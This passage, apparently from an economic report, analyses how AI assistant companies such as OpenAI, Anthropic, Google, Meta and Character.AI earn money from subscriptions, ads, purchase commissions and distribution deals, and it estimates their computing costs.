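Fewer people subscribed in the summer than in December, so all three figures are somewhat too high for the third quarter. Still, the first mix looks unlikely because it would put enterprise sales above 70% of revenue, and a company preparing to sell shares would probably have announced a figure that high instead of just "a majority". Consumer subscriptions most likely earned between $3 billion and $4.8 billion, or 15 to 24 times as much as ads.

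The ceiling works out to $16 a year per weekly user and is less than 8% of Google's search revenue for the same quarter.

### Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Other companies publish less about their paid assistants, partly because they bundle them with other services. Google launched AI Pro and AI Ultra in May 2025 at $20 and $250 a month, and both plans include online storage. Alphabet said in early 2026 that it had more than 325 million paid subscriptions across its consumer services, but most are for YouTube and storage. Someone who pays for AI Pro to get two terabytes of storage might never use Gemini.

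Microsoft charged people who already subscribed to its office software. In January 2025 it added Copilot to Microsoft 365 for consumers and raised the US price by $3 a month. It had about 89 million consumer subscribers by mid-2025. The increase would have brought in $3.2 billion a year if all of them had paid it, but the real amount must be lower because prices vary by country and subscribers can switch to a "Classic" plan without Copilot. Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that the company had not told customers about the cheaper option.

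In terms of the formula, Microsoft raised the share who pay to nearly 100% by making the assistant hard to opt out of, so the revenue is a poor measure of how many people wanted it.

In early 2026, according to Aigazine, the research company YipitData estimated that ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Team plans had 13 to 14 million paid users, Gemini's paid plans about 3 million, and Claude's nearly 2 million. OpenAI itself counted more than 50 million consumer subscribers at about the same time. YipitData left out ChatGPT's Go plan, which might explain some of the gap but probably not most of it, since Go had only about 3 million subscribers at the start of the year. The estimates are more useful for comparing companies, and they give ChatGPT more than four times as many paid users as Gemini and about seven times as many as Claude. Even these ratios would be wrong if the data came mainly from countries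 where one of the three does unusually well.

Anthropic has since disclosed about 40 million users in its IPO documents, without separating individuals from businesses, according to the Chinese financial news report *ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围* (东方财富网, 2026).

### Compared with Netflix and Spotify

Netflix and Spotify are examples of mature consumer subscription businesses. Netflix said in January 2026 that it had passed 325 million paid memberships, and its 2025 revenue was about $45 billion. Spotify ended 2025 with about 290 million paying subscribers.

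| Service | Paying subscribers | Share of users who pay | Monthly revenue per paying subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, December 2026 | Over 100 million, including business | 8% (weekly users) | Probably $10–19 for consumers |
| Netflix, end of 2025 | Over 325 million | Nearly all | About $12 |
| Spotify, end of 2025 | About 290 million | 39% (monthly users) | Under €5 |

ChatGPT already earns at least about as much per subscriber as Netflix and much more than Spotify, but a smaller share of its users pay than Spotify's. The true difference in share is even larger than the table suggests, because ChatGPT must have more monthly users than weekly ones. Spotify persuades people to pay by making the free version mildly annoying, with interruptions between songs and limits on choosing tracks on a phone. A free ChatGPT user with unlimited text chats has less reason to upgrade.

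Spotify is also the closest precedent for mixing subscriptions with ads. After many years of selling both, it earned about €1.8 billion from ads in 2025, a little over a tenth of its revenue. It earned €4 or €5 in ads for each free user, compared with more than €50 for each subscriber. After less than a year, ChatGPT's ads already earn over half as much per user as Spotify's. But Spotify cannot tell when a listener is shopping for something, so its ad revenue per user is a poor guide to the most an assistant could earn.

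### Character.AI: long conversations, little revenue

Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters, failed despite its devoted audience. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Character.AI said a buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of just over $32 million.

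Character.AI made most of its money from a $9.99 monthly subscription with extras such as voice calls. In mid-2025 it had 20 million monthly users and annualized revenue of about $30 million, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Even if all of that revenue had come from subscriptions, only about 250,000 people, or 1.25% of users, would have been paying. The share of ChatGPT users who pay is more than six times higher.

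The company's revenue of $30 million a year works out to $2.5 million a month. Most of its costs were for inference, which ran to "millions of dollars" a month, according to the investor research site Sacra. Inference alone could therefore have used up all the revenue, before salaries or legal fees.

Heavy use raises Character.AI's costs but not its subscription revenue. Someone who chats for three hours a day pays the same $9.99 as someone who chats once a week, and costs far more to serve. A free user who chats for three hours brings in nothing. The company tried to cut its costs by replacing its own models with free ones from companies such as Meta and DeepSeek. It also tested ads in a social feed. Users show very little intent to buy anything during role-play, but they at least expected to see ads in a feed.

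Besides its money problems, the company faced lawsuits from families over the deaths of users who were minors. Fortune (2025) reported that in October 2025 the company limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day and said it would end their open-ended chats by November 25. That removed some of its most active users. The company had hoped to reach $50 million in annualized revenue by the end of that year. Because it had these other problems, its failure is weak evidence that assistants in general can't support themselves, but it shows that hours of use are worth little unless someone pays for them.

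### A model of mixed plans

A better free plan attracts more people and may earn more from ads, but it also gives subscribers a reason to stop paying. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues built a mathematical model of how good a company should make its free plan and how many ads the plan should carry.

In the model, people differ only in how much they value quality, which covers anything that takes more computing, such as a stronger AI model or higher usage limits. This value, *v*, is spread evenly across people between 0 and 1. The company doesn't know anyone's *v*, so it offers a range of plans and lets people choose. Each plan has a quality *q*, an ad intensity *a* between 0 (no ads) and 1 (the maximum), and a price.

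Ads make the service less useful. They may push a recommendation toward a worse product, or lead people to withhold details that would have improved the answer. The user's gain from a plan is

gain = *v* × *q* × (1 − *d* × *a*) − price

where *d* is the share of quality that a full load of ads destroys. The company also earns money from each user's ads:

ad revenue = *k* × *q* × *a* + *b* × (*a* − *a*²/2)

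The first term increases with the quality of the service, because a longer and more precise conversation reveals more about what to advertise. The second term is the ad revenue that doesn't depend on quality, and each additional ad adds less to it than the one before. Providing quality *q* costs *c* × *q*²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last.

The table compares the most profitable plans with and without ads. It uses settings from one of Ji and colleagues' illustrations (*d* = 0.6, *k* = 0.2, *b* = 0.15, *c* = 1) and converts the results to monthly prices at an arbitrary $50 per unit.

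| Value of quality (*v*) | No ads: quality | Price | User's gain | Ads allowed: quality, and what is left after ads | Ad intensity | Price | User's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | – | $0 | 0.12, leaving 0.05 | Full | $0.78 | $0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | $5.50 | $0.50 | 0.28, leaving 0.11 | Full | $2.38 | $0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | $19.50 | $4.50 | 0.53, leaving 0.39 | 43% | $12.78 | $2.92 |
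| 0.9 | 0.80 | $28.00 | $8.00 | 0.80, leaving 0.80 | None | $29.87 | $6.13 |

### Who gains and who loses

The person at 0.4 gets a service that the company would not otherwise have offered. The person at 0.6 has a worse experience than before, because ads cut the plan's quality by more than half, but the lower price more than makes up for it. For the person at 0.8, the price falls by $6.72 but the service becomes $8.31 less valuable, a net loss of $1.59.

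The surprise is the last row. This person never sees an ad, gets exactly the same service as before, and pays $1.87 more.

The company can raise the top price without losing the customer at 0.9 because ads make the cheaper plan a worse alternative. Without ads, that customer could move down to the $19.50 plan and gain $7.50, but with ads, moving down gives a gain of only $4.88.

In this example, about 42% of people gain, 33% lose and 25% are unaffected. The losses outweigh the gains, so users as a group are about 17% worse off, although the company's extra profit exceeds their net loss. In other settings, users as a group can be better off. Ji and colleagues find that people on partial-ad or ad-free plans lose in every setting where the company sells plans with full, partial and no ads.

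They also find that when ads earn more per view, plans with some ads become cheaper and ad-free plans become more expensive. OpenAI has in effect raised the price of its ad-free $200 Pro plan for many new subscribers by giving them a lower usage allowance than existing ones. The plan is for heavy users, and the cost of serving them explains the change at least as well as ad revenue does.

If better service raises ad revenue enough, the company may improve its cheap plans until they match the expensive ones, and then it can no longer charge different prices. The Free and Go plans moved in this direction when both got unlimited text chats, though competition for users could also have caused that change.

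### Why a moderate limit on ads can be best for users

If a regulator limits how many ads any plan can carry, the cheap plans become less irritating, but they also lose some of the ad revenue that paid for their quality.

Ji and colleagues work through a case where ads do severe damage and also earn a lot from better service (*d* = 0.9, *k* = 0.5, *b* = 0.18). On the same $50 scale, the average user gains $1.58 with no limit on ads, $2.08 with a complete ban, and $2.45 with a limit at 78% of the maximum intensity.

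The moderate limit on ads also helps premium subscribers, who never see ads. With fewer ads, the cheaper plans become a more attractive alternative, so the company has to offer premium subscribers a better deal to keep them from switching.

A tighter limit on ads is not always better than a looser one. In the same case, a range of strict limits leaves users worse off than a ban would, because the company no longer earns enough from ads to give most low-value users a useful service, and the remaining ads still make the middle plans worse.

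A *d* of 0.9 means that a full ad load destroys nine-tenths of an assistant's usefulness. That seems far too high for a labeled box below the answer, but it might suit an assistant that lets advertisers pay to influence its advice. In the table's milder case, a slight limit on ads makes users worse off than no limit, because some low-value users go back to getting nothing, while a complete ban makes users as a group better off. The model shows that a moderate limit can be better than either no limit or a complete ban, but to choose well, a regulator would need to know which case applies to ChatGPT, and the model can't establish that.

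### Why cheaper computing can raise ad revenue

If computing costs fall, the company can afford to provide a better service. This makes ads more valuable, but it also increases the harm they do by spoiling the service. For people who already pay a fair amount, the second effect is larger, so the company shows them fewer ads or none. Ad revenue might fall as a result.

Halving the computing cost in the table's example (*c* = 0.5) gives the opposite result. The share of people on ad-free plans rises from 15% to 22%. Revenue from people who see some ads falls by about 17%, since there are fewer of them. But the quality of the fully ad-supported plans doubles, and ad revenue from their users rises by about 22%, so total ad revenue rises by roughly 12%.

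This depends on ads becoming more valuable as the service improves, which can't continue forever. If an answer already identifies the right boots, making the model twice as good won't make the answer twice as useful to a boot shop. In a version where each improvement adds less ad value than the last, Ji and colleagues find that halving the cost raises ad revenue by only 3.6%.

The example also counts ad revenue from people who get no value from the service, about a fifth of the total before costs fall. The model assumes they stay because they have nothing better to do, but real users would close the app, so the model probably overstates what the cheapest plans can earn.

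### What changes when there are rivals

The model has only one company, so anyone who dislikes its plans must go without. The first result depends heavily on that assumption.

In the table, the $29.87 plan costs $16 to provide. A rival could sell the same quality without ads for $25 and make $9 a month on each customer. The person at 0.9 would then be better off than before the first company introduced ads. Several rivals would push the price down further.

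Competition would also help the person at 0.4, whom the company refuses to serve when it can't sell ads. A plan with a quality of 0.4 would cost $4 to provide and be worth $8 to them. The company doesn't offer it because a good cheap plan would tempt its better-paying customers to switch. A rival without those customers would have no reason to withhold it. So part of the benefit of ads in the model comes from fixing a problem caused by the lack of competition.

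Ji and colleagues checked a simplified version of the model that includes competition. Higher ad earnings still pushed the prices of partly ad-supported and ad-free plans in opposite directions, but this version doesn't determine how rivals would set their prices.

In the real market, AI assistants have rivals. Google offers Gemini free without ads, and Anthropic does the same with Claude. Bloomberg attributed OpenAI's renewed growth partly to "aggressive price cuts", according to Dina, although those may have been mostly for businesses. With this competition, ads should raise the price of ad-free plans by less than the model suggests, if at all. However, an assistant that remembers three years of conversations is hard to leave, which gives its owner some monopoly power. The finding that ads can pay for a better free plan seems more likely to hold, because companies that compete for free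 users have to spend some of their ad revenue on keeping them.

### Companies that refuse ads

According to Qiu and Mei, Anthropic's promise to keep ads out of Claude rules out sponsored links beside a conversation, advertisers' influence over answers, and product placements users did not ask for.

Anthropic explained why it keeps ads out of Claude in a February 2026 post, *Claude is a space to think*. It argued that people tell an assistant things they would not type into a search engine, and that an ad next to them would feel out of place. Ads would also give the company a motive that conflicts with the user's interest. If someone mentions sleeping badly, for example, an assistant with ads has a reason to look for something to sell rather than simply ask about stress and habits. Anthropic added that ads reward keeping people in the app longer, even though the most useful conversation may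 be a short one. It left open the possibility of changing its policy and promised to explain why if it did.

Anthropic gives up little revenue by pledging not to run ads. If its 40 million users each brought in $2.50 a year, as ChatGPT's do, ads would earn it $100 million a year. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, mostly from businesses, so ads would add about 0.15% at that annual rate. This doesn't make its reasons insincere, but Anthropic hasn't yet had to keep the pledge when doing so meant giving up a lot of revenue.

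Perplexity tried ads and gave them up. It began showing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024, stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025, and told the Financial Times in February 2026 that it was phasing ads out. An executive said that ads would make people doubt the answers, and that people who doubt the answers won't pay for a subscription. Dropping ads also made financial sense, because Perplexity had earned very little from them and charged $20 a month or more for its paid plans. Losing one subscriber would have cost it as much as it could earn from showing ads to many free users.

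OpenAI says ads pay for free access to ChatGPT. When Anthropic mocked ChatGPT's ads in its Super Bowl commercials, Altman replied on X that "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people". He argued that OpenAI has a different problem to solve because far more people use ChatGPT without paying than use Claude at all.

ChatGPT and Claude both have free versions. About 1.1 billion people use ChatGPT each week without paying, roughly eleven for every subscriber. If the average subscriber pays $15 a month, subscriptions bring in about $16 a year for every free user, compared with less than $3 from ads at the December run rate. Subscribers and investors therefore still pay for most of the free access that OpenAI credits to ads. If people kept upgrading at this year's pace, OpenAI would need ads less to fund free access, but most of its growth is now in countries where even $5 a month is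 a lot to pay.

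## Purchase commissions, ad targeting elsewhere and distribution deals

Besides selling subscriptions and ads in the chat, an assistant's owner can earn commissions on purchases or use the assistant to help target ads on its other services. Placement deals with phone makers involve far larger sums, but the owner of the assistant or search engine usually pays the phone maker. OpenAI has probably earned very little from commissions so far, while Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, the iPhone's browser.

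### One purchase, from question to payment

OpenAI began letting people buy products inside ChatGPT in September 2025 through a feature called Instant Checkout. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes the steps, and an invented $100 pair of boots can illustrate them.

OpenAI said that when ChatGPT suggested products, such as waterproof boots, it ranked them by relevance alone and did not favor those with Instant Checkout. If several shops sold the same product, however, ChatGPT considered whether each shop had Instant Checkout, along with price, availability and quality.

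The user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the address, shipping and card. ChatGPT sent the order to the shop's system with a payment token, a stand-in for the card that worked only for that shop and that amount. The shop accepted the order, charged the card through its usual payment company, and shipped the boots.

The shop then owed OpenAI a commission. OpenAI called this "a small fee" without giving a rate. Shopify, which runs the online stores of millions of merchants, said its merchants would pay 4%, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*. That is $4 on the boots. Payment processing brought the shop's total cost to about 7%, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify confirms a 4% fee on sales made through ChatGPT* (2026). The shop therefore kept about $93, before paying for the boots.

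Google and Microsoft charged Shopify merchants nothing extra for sales through AI Mode, Gemini and Copilot. Shopify planned to turn on those channels by default, while merchants had to opt in to selling through ChatGPT.

### Why Instant Checkout failed

Only about 12 Shopify merchants ever went live with Instant Checkout, according to EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout*. OpenAI also never built a system for collecting state sales taxes. EcomCrew took that as a sign of low sales, but it could equally have been one reason so few merchants joined.

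Larger sellers were disappointed too. Etsy told Modern Retail that it had not seen a large volume of sales (*What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, 2026). According to Search Engine Land, Walmart offered about 200,000 products in ChatGPT from November 2025 and found that shoppers bought a third as often there as when they clicked through to its website.

Daniel Danker, a Walmart executive, blamed the checkout for handling one item at a time. He said customers worried about getting five boxes when they wanted everything in one, and many already had other things in their Walmart carts. Walmart's comparison was not a controlled experiment, and people who click through to a store may already be more likely to buy. But a threefold difference is large, and Walmart stopped using the feature.

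Retailers also had reasons to keep control of checkout. An executive at a large specialty retailer told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout would need coupons, loyalty programs, live stock levels and store pickup. When a retailer only fills an order placed in ChatGPT, it also loses the chance to show the customer other products, such as socks to go with a pair of boots.

On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* that merchants would use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products. It has not published how much it earned from commissions. At a 4% commission, 100,000 orders of $100 each would have brought in only $400,000.

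Most merchants stayed on ChatGPT without selling through it directly. Walmart put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, while Instacart and Lowe's built apps there that send customers to their websites to pay. Gap, by contrast, agreed to sell directly within Gemini, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026).

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI returned to payments on November 13, 2026, with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents buy things on websites. The company said in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* that the service would start with US subscribers to its expensive Pro plan.

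To buy the same boots, the user asks an agent, checks the order and the total, and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. Visa, Mastercard or American Express then issues a token with its own card number. The shop gets paid as it would for any card purchase, and OpenAI is not taking a cut for now, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026).

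OpenAI expects that people will eventually set a spending limit and let the agent do all the buying. If that happens, commissions may become more important, because someone who never looks at the options can't click on an ad.

But an agent can buy only from sellers that allow it. United Airlines, Delta and Amazon bar agents from making purchases, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Some other websites block agents by accident, and fraud software can mistake a legitimate order for one made with a stolen card.

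### Whether shoppers sent by assistants buy

The best study of sales after a click from ChatGPT is Kaiser and Schulze's *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites* (2026), which covers 973 online stores in the year to July 2025. Its estimates are adjusted for differences between stores and devices. Visitors from ChatGPT were about twice as likely to buy as visitors from ads on social networks. Visitors from unpaid search results were 13% more likely to buy than those from ChatGPT, and visitors from search ads were about 45% more likely.

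Newer figures from Adobe, whose software tracks visits to retail sites, show that US shoppers who came from AI services in July 2026 bought 60% more often than other visitors and brought in 53% more revenue per visit, according to Digital Commerce 360. This implies that their average order was about 4% smaller (1.53 ÷ 1.60 ≈ 0.96).

The two sets of results may both be right. Adobe found that AI visitors bought more often than other visitors in every month from September 2025 to July 2026, a run that began just after Kaiser and Schulze's data ended. Kaiser and Schulze had also found that the purchase rate of ChatGPT visitors was rising over time. But Adobe compares AI visitors with the average of all other visitors, including people who tapped an Instagram ad, so its figures don't show that AI visitors now buy more often than search visitors. Adobe would not disclose the underlying purchase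 rates, according to Chief Marketer's *AI Delivers High-Value Shoppers to Retailers, New Data Finds*.

A commission on these click-through sales could replace the one on in-chat sales, though it would be difficult to prove where the customer came from. If Walmart's threefold difference holds generally, a 1.3% fee on purchases at the shop's own website would earn OpenAI about the same as a 4% fee on purchases inside ChatGPT.

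*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) found that users clicked through to another site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The gap per question is even wider, because a ChatGPT session can include many questions.

People act on what ChatGPT recommends. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked a consumer panel's AI conversations to its members' visits to 20 large retailers. After the assistant recommended a store or one of its products, 89% of visits to that store showed no sign of coming through the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search. Many people seem to have seen a product's name in the chat and then searched for it.

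Some of these people would have visited the store anyway. The link accounted for about one in five of the visits above their usual number, so a commission tied to it would miss most of the customers the assistant sent. Google may get to sell an ad shown to someone who has already chosen a product in ChatGPT. The study's authors work for Scrunch AI, which sells brands tools for tracking how they appear in AI answers, so they have an interest in showing that links understate AI's influence. The study also could not measure whether anyone bought anything.

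### $4, or many times that from a search ad

Kaiser and Schulze's data also allow a rough comparison between OpenAI's commission and what Google earns from search ads. In six months, the stores in their study took in $3.19 billion from 1.53 billion visits through search ads, or $2.09 a visit. At that rate, a store needs about 48 visits to sell $100 worth of goods, so Google would match OpenAI's $4 commission by charging just over 8 cents a click.

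| Price per click | Google's revenue on $100 of sales | OpenAI's 4% commission |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cents | $4 | $4 |
| 25 cents | $12 | $4 |
| 50 cents | $24 | $4 |
| 63 cents | $30 | $4 |

The last row is the limit for a shop that makes $30 on the boots before advertising. A shop that expected to keep most of that $30 would bid less, but competition pushes bids up.

With a flat commission, the shop keeps any remaining profit. It also works poorly for products such as insurance, where the advertiser's profit on a new customer can be large compared with the first payment. OpenAI could raise its rate, but merchants were reluctant to pay even 4%.

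The calculation may explain why OpenAI has put more effort into ads than commissions. OpenAI suggests that advertisers bid a maximum of $3 to $5 per click, so one or two clicks could bring in as much as the commission on a $100 sale. Shopify merchants have been able to connect their stores to ChatGPT's ad system since September 2026, according to *Shopify becomes OpenAI’s first e-commerce partner with ChatGPT Ads integration* (Nichols, 2026).

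Commissions could still bring in substantial revenue if many people bought through ChatGPT. To match the ad business's $3 billion annual run rate at a 4% commission, OpenAI would need $75 billion in sales a year. That is about $62 per weekly user, a small amount for a household that regularly buys online. But only 2.1% of ChatGPT conversations involve something a person could buy, according to research cited by Kaiser and Schulze, and so far most people have preferred to pay elsewhere.

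### Amazon's own assistant

Amazon has an easier job because customers who talk to its shopping assistant, Rufus, are already in its store. Amazon launched Rufus in 2024. In October 2025, chief executive Andy Jassy said that 250 million customers had used it that year, and that those who used it while shopping were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. He also said it was on track to add more than $10 billion in annualized sales. Amazon raised that figure to nearly $12 billion in February 2026.

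The 60% figure doesn't measure how many sales Rufus caused. Someone who asks whether a tent fits four people is probably closer to buying one than someone browsing tents, and would be more likely to buy even if the assistant didn't help.

The $12 billion is supposed to include only sales that would not have happened without Rufus. Amazon told Fortune that it counts purchases over a rolling seven days, so it includes someone who asks about tents on Monday and buys one on Friday. A longer window includes more delayed purchases, but also more that would have happened anyway. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well Amazon subtracts those, and Amazon has not published its method in enough detail for outsiders to check. Hiding Rufus from a random group of customers and comparing their purchases with other customers' would give a more reliable figure.

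Even if the figure is right, the $12 billion is what customers spend, and Amazon does not keep all of it. Amazon usually charges outside sellers 8% to 15% of the price. If those sellers made all the added sales and paid 15%, Amazon would collect $1.8 billion a year in fees, plus whatever they spent on ads.

On a $100 sale at 15%, Amazon earns $15, almost four times OpenAI's old commission. It therefore has good reason to keep ChatGPT's agents out and steer customers to its own assistant. It can also use the assistant to sell more goods, without needing it to earn revenue of its own.

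### Meta: chat in one app, see ads in another

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, can earn money from its Meta AI assistant without showing ads in conversations. In October 2025, it announced that from December 16 it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see on its other services. Someone who asks Meta AI about mountain trails may later see an ad for hiking boots on Instagram.

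When Meta uses a person's conversation with its AI assistant to choose an ad, the advertiser pays for the ad through the usual auction. The advertiser doesn't pay a separate rate for the information from the conversation and can't see what the person wrote. Meta gains only if the conversation helps it pick a better-fitting ad.

At launch, the policy did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, where privacy rules are stricter. Meta said it would not use conversations about sensitive subjects such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to choose ads. Where the policy applies, users can adjust their ad settings, but they can opt out entirely only by not using the assistant. Meta uses WhatsApp conversations to target ads only if the user has linked that account to its other apps.

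Qiu and Mei found that by May 2026 Meta had also described a shopping mode for Meta AI but had not disclosed any paid placement in its answers.

Meta has not published any revenue gain from using AI conversations to target ads. Its ads brought in about $196 billion in 2025, so a 1% increase would be worth almost $2 billion a year, at least twice what ChatGPT's ads are likely to earn in 2026. Outsiders couldn't detect a gain that small in Meta's accounts. They could compare its growth in countries where it does and doesn't use conversations this way, but exchange rates and European limits on personalized ads would easily hide a 1% difference.

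The effect may be modest, because Meta already knows which posts people linger on and, through code on other companies' websites, much of what they shop for. A conversation about boots is most useful for ad targeting when the person has shown no other sign of wanting them.

Most of the advertising gains that Meta attributes to AI have nothing to do with its assistant. In mid-2025 it credited a new ad-selection model with raising the number of purchases and other results from ads by about 5% on Instagram and 3% in Facebook's feed. That model learns from what people do across Meta's apps and would work just as well if no one had ever chatted with Meta AI. Counting such gains as assistant revenue would greatly overstate what the assistant earns.

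### Paying to be the default

Searches typed into the address bar of an iPhone's browser go to Google unless the user has changed the setting. Google pays Apple for that position with a share of the ad revenue from those searches. According to evidence in the US government's antitrust case against Google, Apple's share was 36%, or about $20 billion in 2022. Google's payments to all browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks for default placement totaled $26.3 billion in 2021. Google counts these payments as part of its traffic acquisition costs.

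If Google earned $24 from ads on the $100 sale above and the shopper had used Safari, Google would owe Apple about $8.60, more than twice the commission OpenAI would have earned.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly through these contracts. The government wanted to force Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop the payments. In September 2025, Mehta rejected both requests, partly because losing the money would hurt the companies that receive it and partly because AI assistants had begun to compete with search.

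Mehta banned exclusive deals for the Gemini app as well as for search. Google can still pay Samsung to install Gemini, but it can't make Samsung keep ChatGPT off its phones in return. Default contracts can last no more than a year, so rivals can bid every year. Google must also share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which could help an AI company build a better search tool. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

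Google has also paid to distribute its assistant, Gemini. A Google executive testified in April 2025 that the company paid Samsung a fixed monthly amount for each phone with Gemini installed, plus a share of any ad revenue from the Gemini app.

### Why Apple pays Google for Gemini

For Siri, Apple pays Google rather than the reverse. In January 2026, the two companies announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's own AI models, including those behind a new version of Siri, on Google's Gemini models. Apple presented the new Siri in June, according to Gulf News' *Apple bets on AI again*. Neither company has published the price, but Bloomberg reported before the announcement that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

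Google pays Apple for search because Google keeps most of the ad revenue. In Siri, Google is only a supplier and has no ads to sell. Apple uses Gemini without Google's branding, as Joux (2026) pointed out in *Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone*.

If the reported price of $1 billion is right, Apple pays Google about $1 for every $20 that Google pays Apple. The $1 billion is less than 0.5% of Google's 2025 search revenue, and it comes from a business customer rather than from people using an assistant.

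Olson (2026) argued in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that the deal gives Google leverage over Apple. It probably gives Google some, because replacing the model behind Siri would take time. But Apple controls what iPhone users see, and they see only Siri's name, so Apple could switch to another company's model without users having to change their habits. OpenAI has less protection than Google against being replaced. Apple added ChatGPT to Siri in December 2024 as an option for harder questions, and Bloomberg reported that neither company was paying the other.

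An AI company without its own phone or browser can attract users directly, pay for placement in other companies' products, or build its own. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users generally open its app or website directly, so OpenAI avoids most of the cost of buying traffic, which takes about a fifth of Google's ad revenue. Perplexity agreed in November 2025 to give Snap $400 million over a year for a place in Snapchat, but by February 2026 the two still hadn't agreed on a broad rollout. OpenAI also released its own browser, Atlas, in October 2025 and has bought a hardware start-up co-founded by Jony Ive, who led the design of the iPhone.

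Building its own products may be more realistic for OpenAI, because it couldn't outbid Google for the default spot on the iPhone. If OpenAI offered Apple the same 36% share of all its ad revenue, Apple would get about $1.1 billion a year at the $3 billion run rate. Even the whole $3 billion would be less than a sixth of what Google paid Apple in 2022.

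## What it costs to serve users, and who makes a profit

OpenAI may pay little for traffic, but it has to pay for the computing behind every ChatGPT answer, including answers to people who never subscribe or click an ad.

### What one answer costs

The cost of an answer depends mainly on how large the model is and how many tokens (words or parts of words) it generates. The model also has to process the conversation so far, which costs less per token because the chips can handle many existing tokens at once.

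If a model costs $2 to run per million tokens written (an invented figure), an answer of 400 tokens, or about 300 words, would cost 0.08 cents. A reasoning model may first write pages of working that the user doesn't see. If that takes 6,000 tokens, the same answer would cost 1.28 cents, sixteen times as much. On a model that costs five times as much to run, it would cost 6.4 cents, which is more than Google earns from an average search.

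Video is far more expensive. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $250 million running its video app Sora in 2025, when users made some 330 million clips (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026, *Can AI companies become profitable?*). That is roughly 75 cents a clip, though the estimate rests on guesses about the length of the clips and OpenAI's profit on them. OpenAI shut Sora down in 2026.

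OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of an ordinary answer, but it can be estimated from the company's spending. OpenAI spent over $8 billion running its models in 2025. Sevilla and colleagues worked out from reports by The Information that about $4.5 billion of that went on paying customers, which leaves around $4 billion for free users. In a study, OpenAI and academic economists counted 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, or about 940 billion a year at that rate. If free users sent between half and all of them, each free message cost between 0.4 and 0.9 cents.

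Electricity is a very small part of the cost of serving users. Altman said in June 2025 that an average query used 0.34 watt-hours, which costs about 0.003 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Most of the rest presumably goes to chips and data centers, which OpenAI has to pay for even when they sit idle at night.

### Cheaper tokens, longer answers

The price of a given amount of AI work keeps falling. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). What customers pay can fall faster or slower than what Anthropic pays. Google claims a 30% drop in its own costs for AI responses in Search.

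Heavier use can cancel out these savings. If the cost of a token falls by 40%, a company saves money only if people use less than 1.67 times as many tokens (1 ÷ 0.6). A reasoning answer uses far more than 1.67 times as many tokens as a quick one, and so does an agent that works for an hour on a single request.

OpenAI's total inference costs were $8.4 billion in 2025, and Sacra cites a projection of $14.1 billion for 2026. ChatGPT averaged perhaps 650 million weekly users in 2025 and 1.05 billion in 2026, so the cost per weekly user is about $13 in both years. The cost totals include business customers, whose use may have grown faster than consumers', but they show no sign that cheaper tokens have made ChatGPT's users cheaper to serve.

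### What a free user costs in a year

ChatGPT had almost 900 million weekly users at the end of 2025, and about 850 million of them paid nothing. Dividing the $4 billion by 850 million gives roughly $5 per free user a year. The audience was smaller for most of 2025, so dividing by its average size gives between $6 and $7.

If free users account for the same share of the projected $14.1 billion in 2026, they will cost about $6.7 billion, or $7 each. This is probably the best available estimate, but it could be too low because OpenAI now gives free users unlimited everyday text chats.

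Ads will bring in an estimated 60 to 75 cents per weekly user in 2026, about a tenth of the cost of serving that user. Even at the $2.50-a-year pace reached after Cyber Monday, they would cover just over a third.

A free user costs OpenAI money from the first message, and brings in money only by clicking an ad or upgrading. Upgrades are worth much more. Someone who pays $15 a month for a year brings in $180, enough to cover the computing for about 25 free users, and ChatGPT has only about eleven free users per subscriber. OpenAI can therefore treat free service as a form of marketing, although it must also pay to serve its subscribers.

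### OpenAI's 2025 accounts

The clearest view of OpenAI's finances comes from audited accounts that leaked in mid-2026. Ed Zitron, a journalist and critic of the company, published the main figures in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the Financial Times verified the documents.

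| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion |
| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion |

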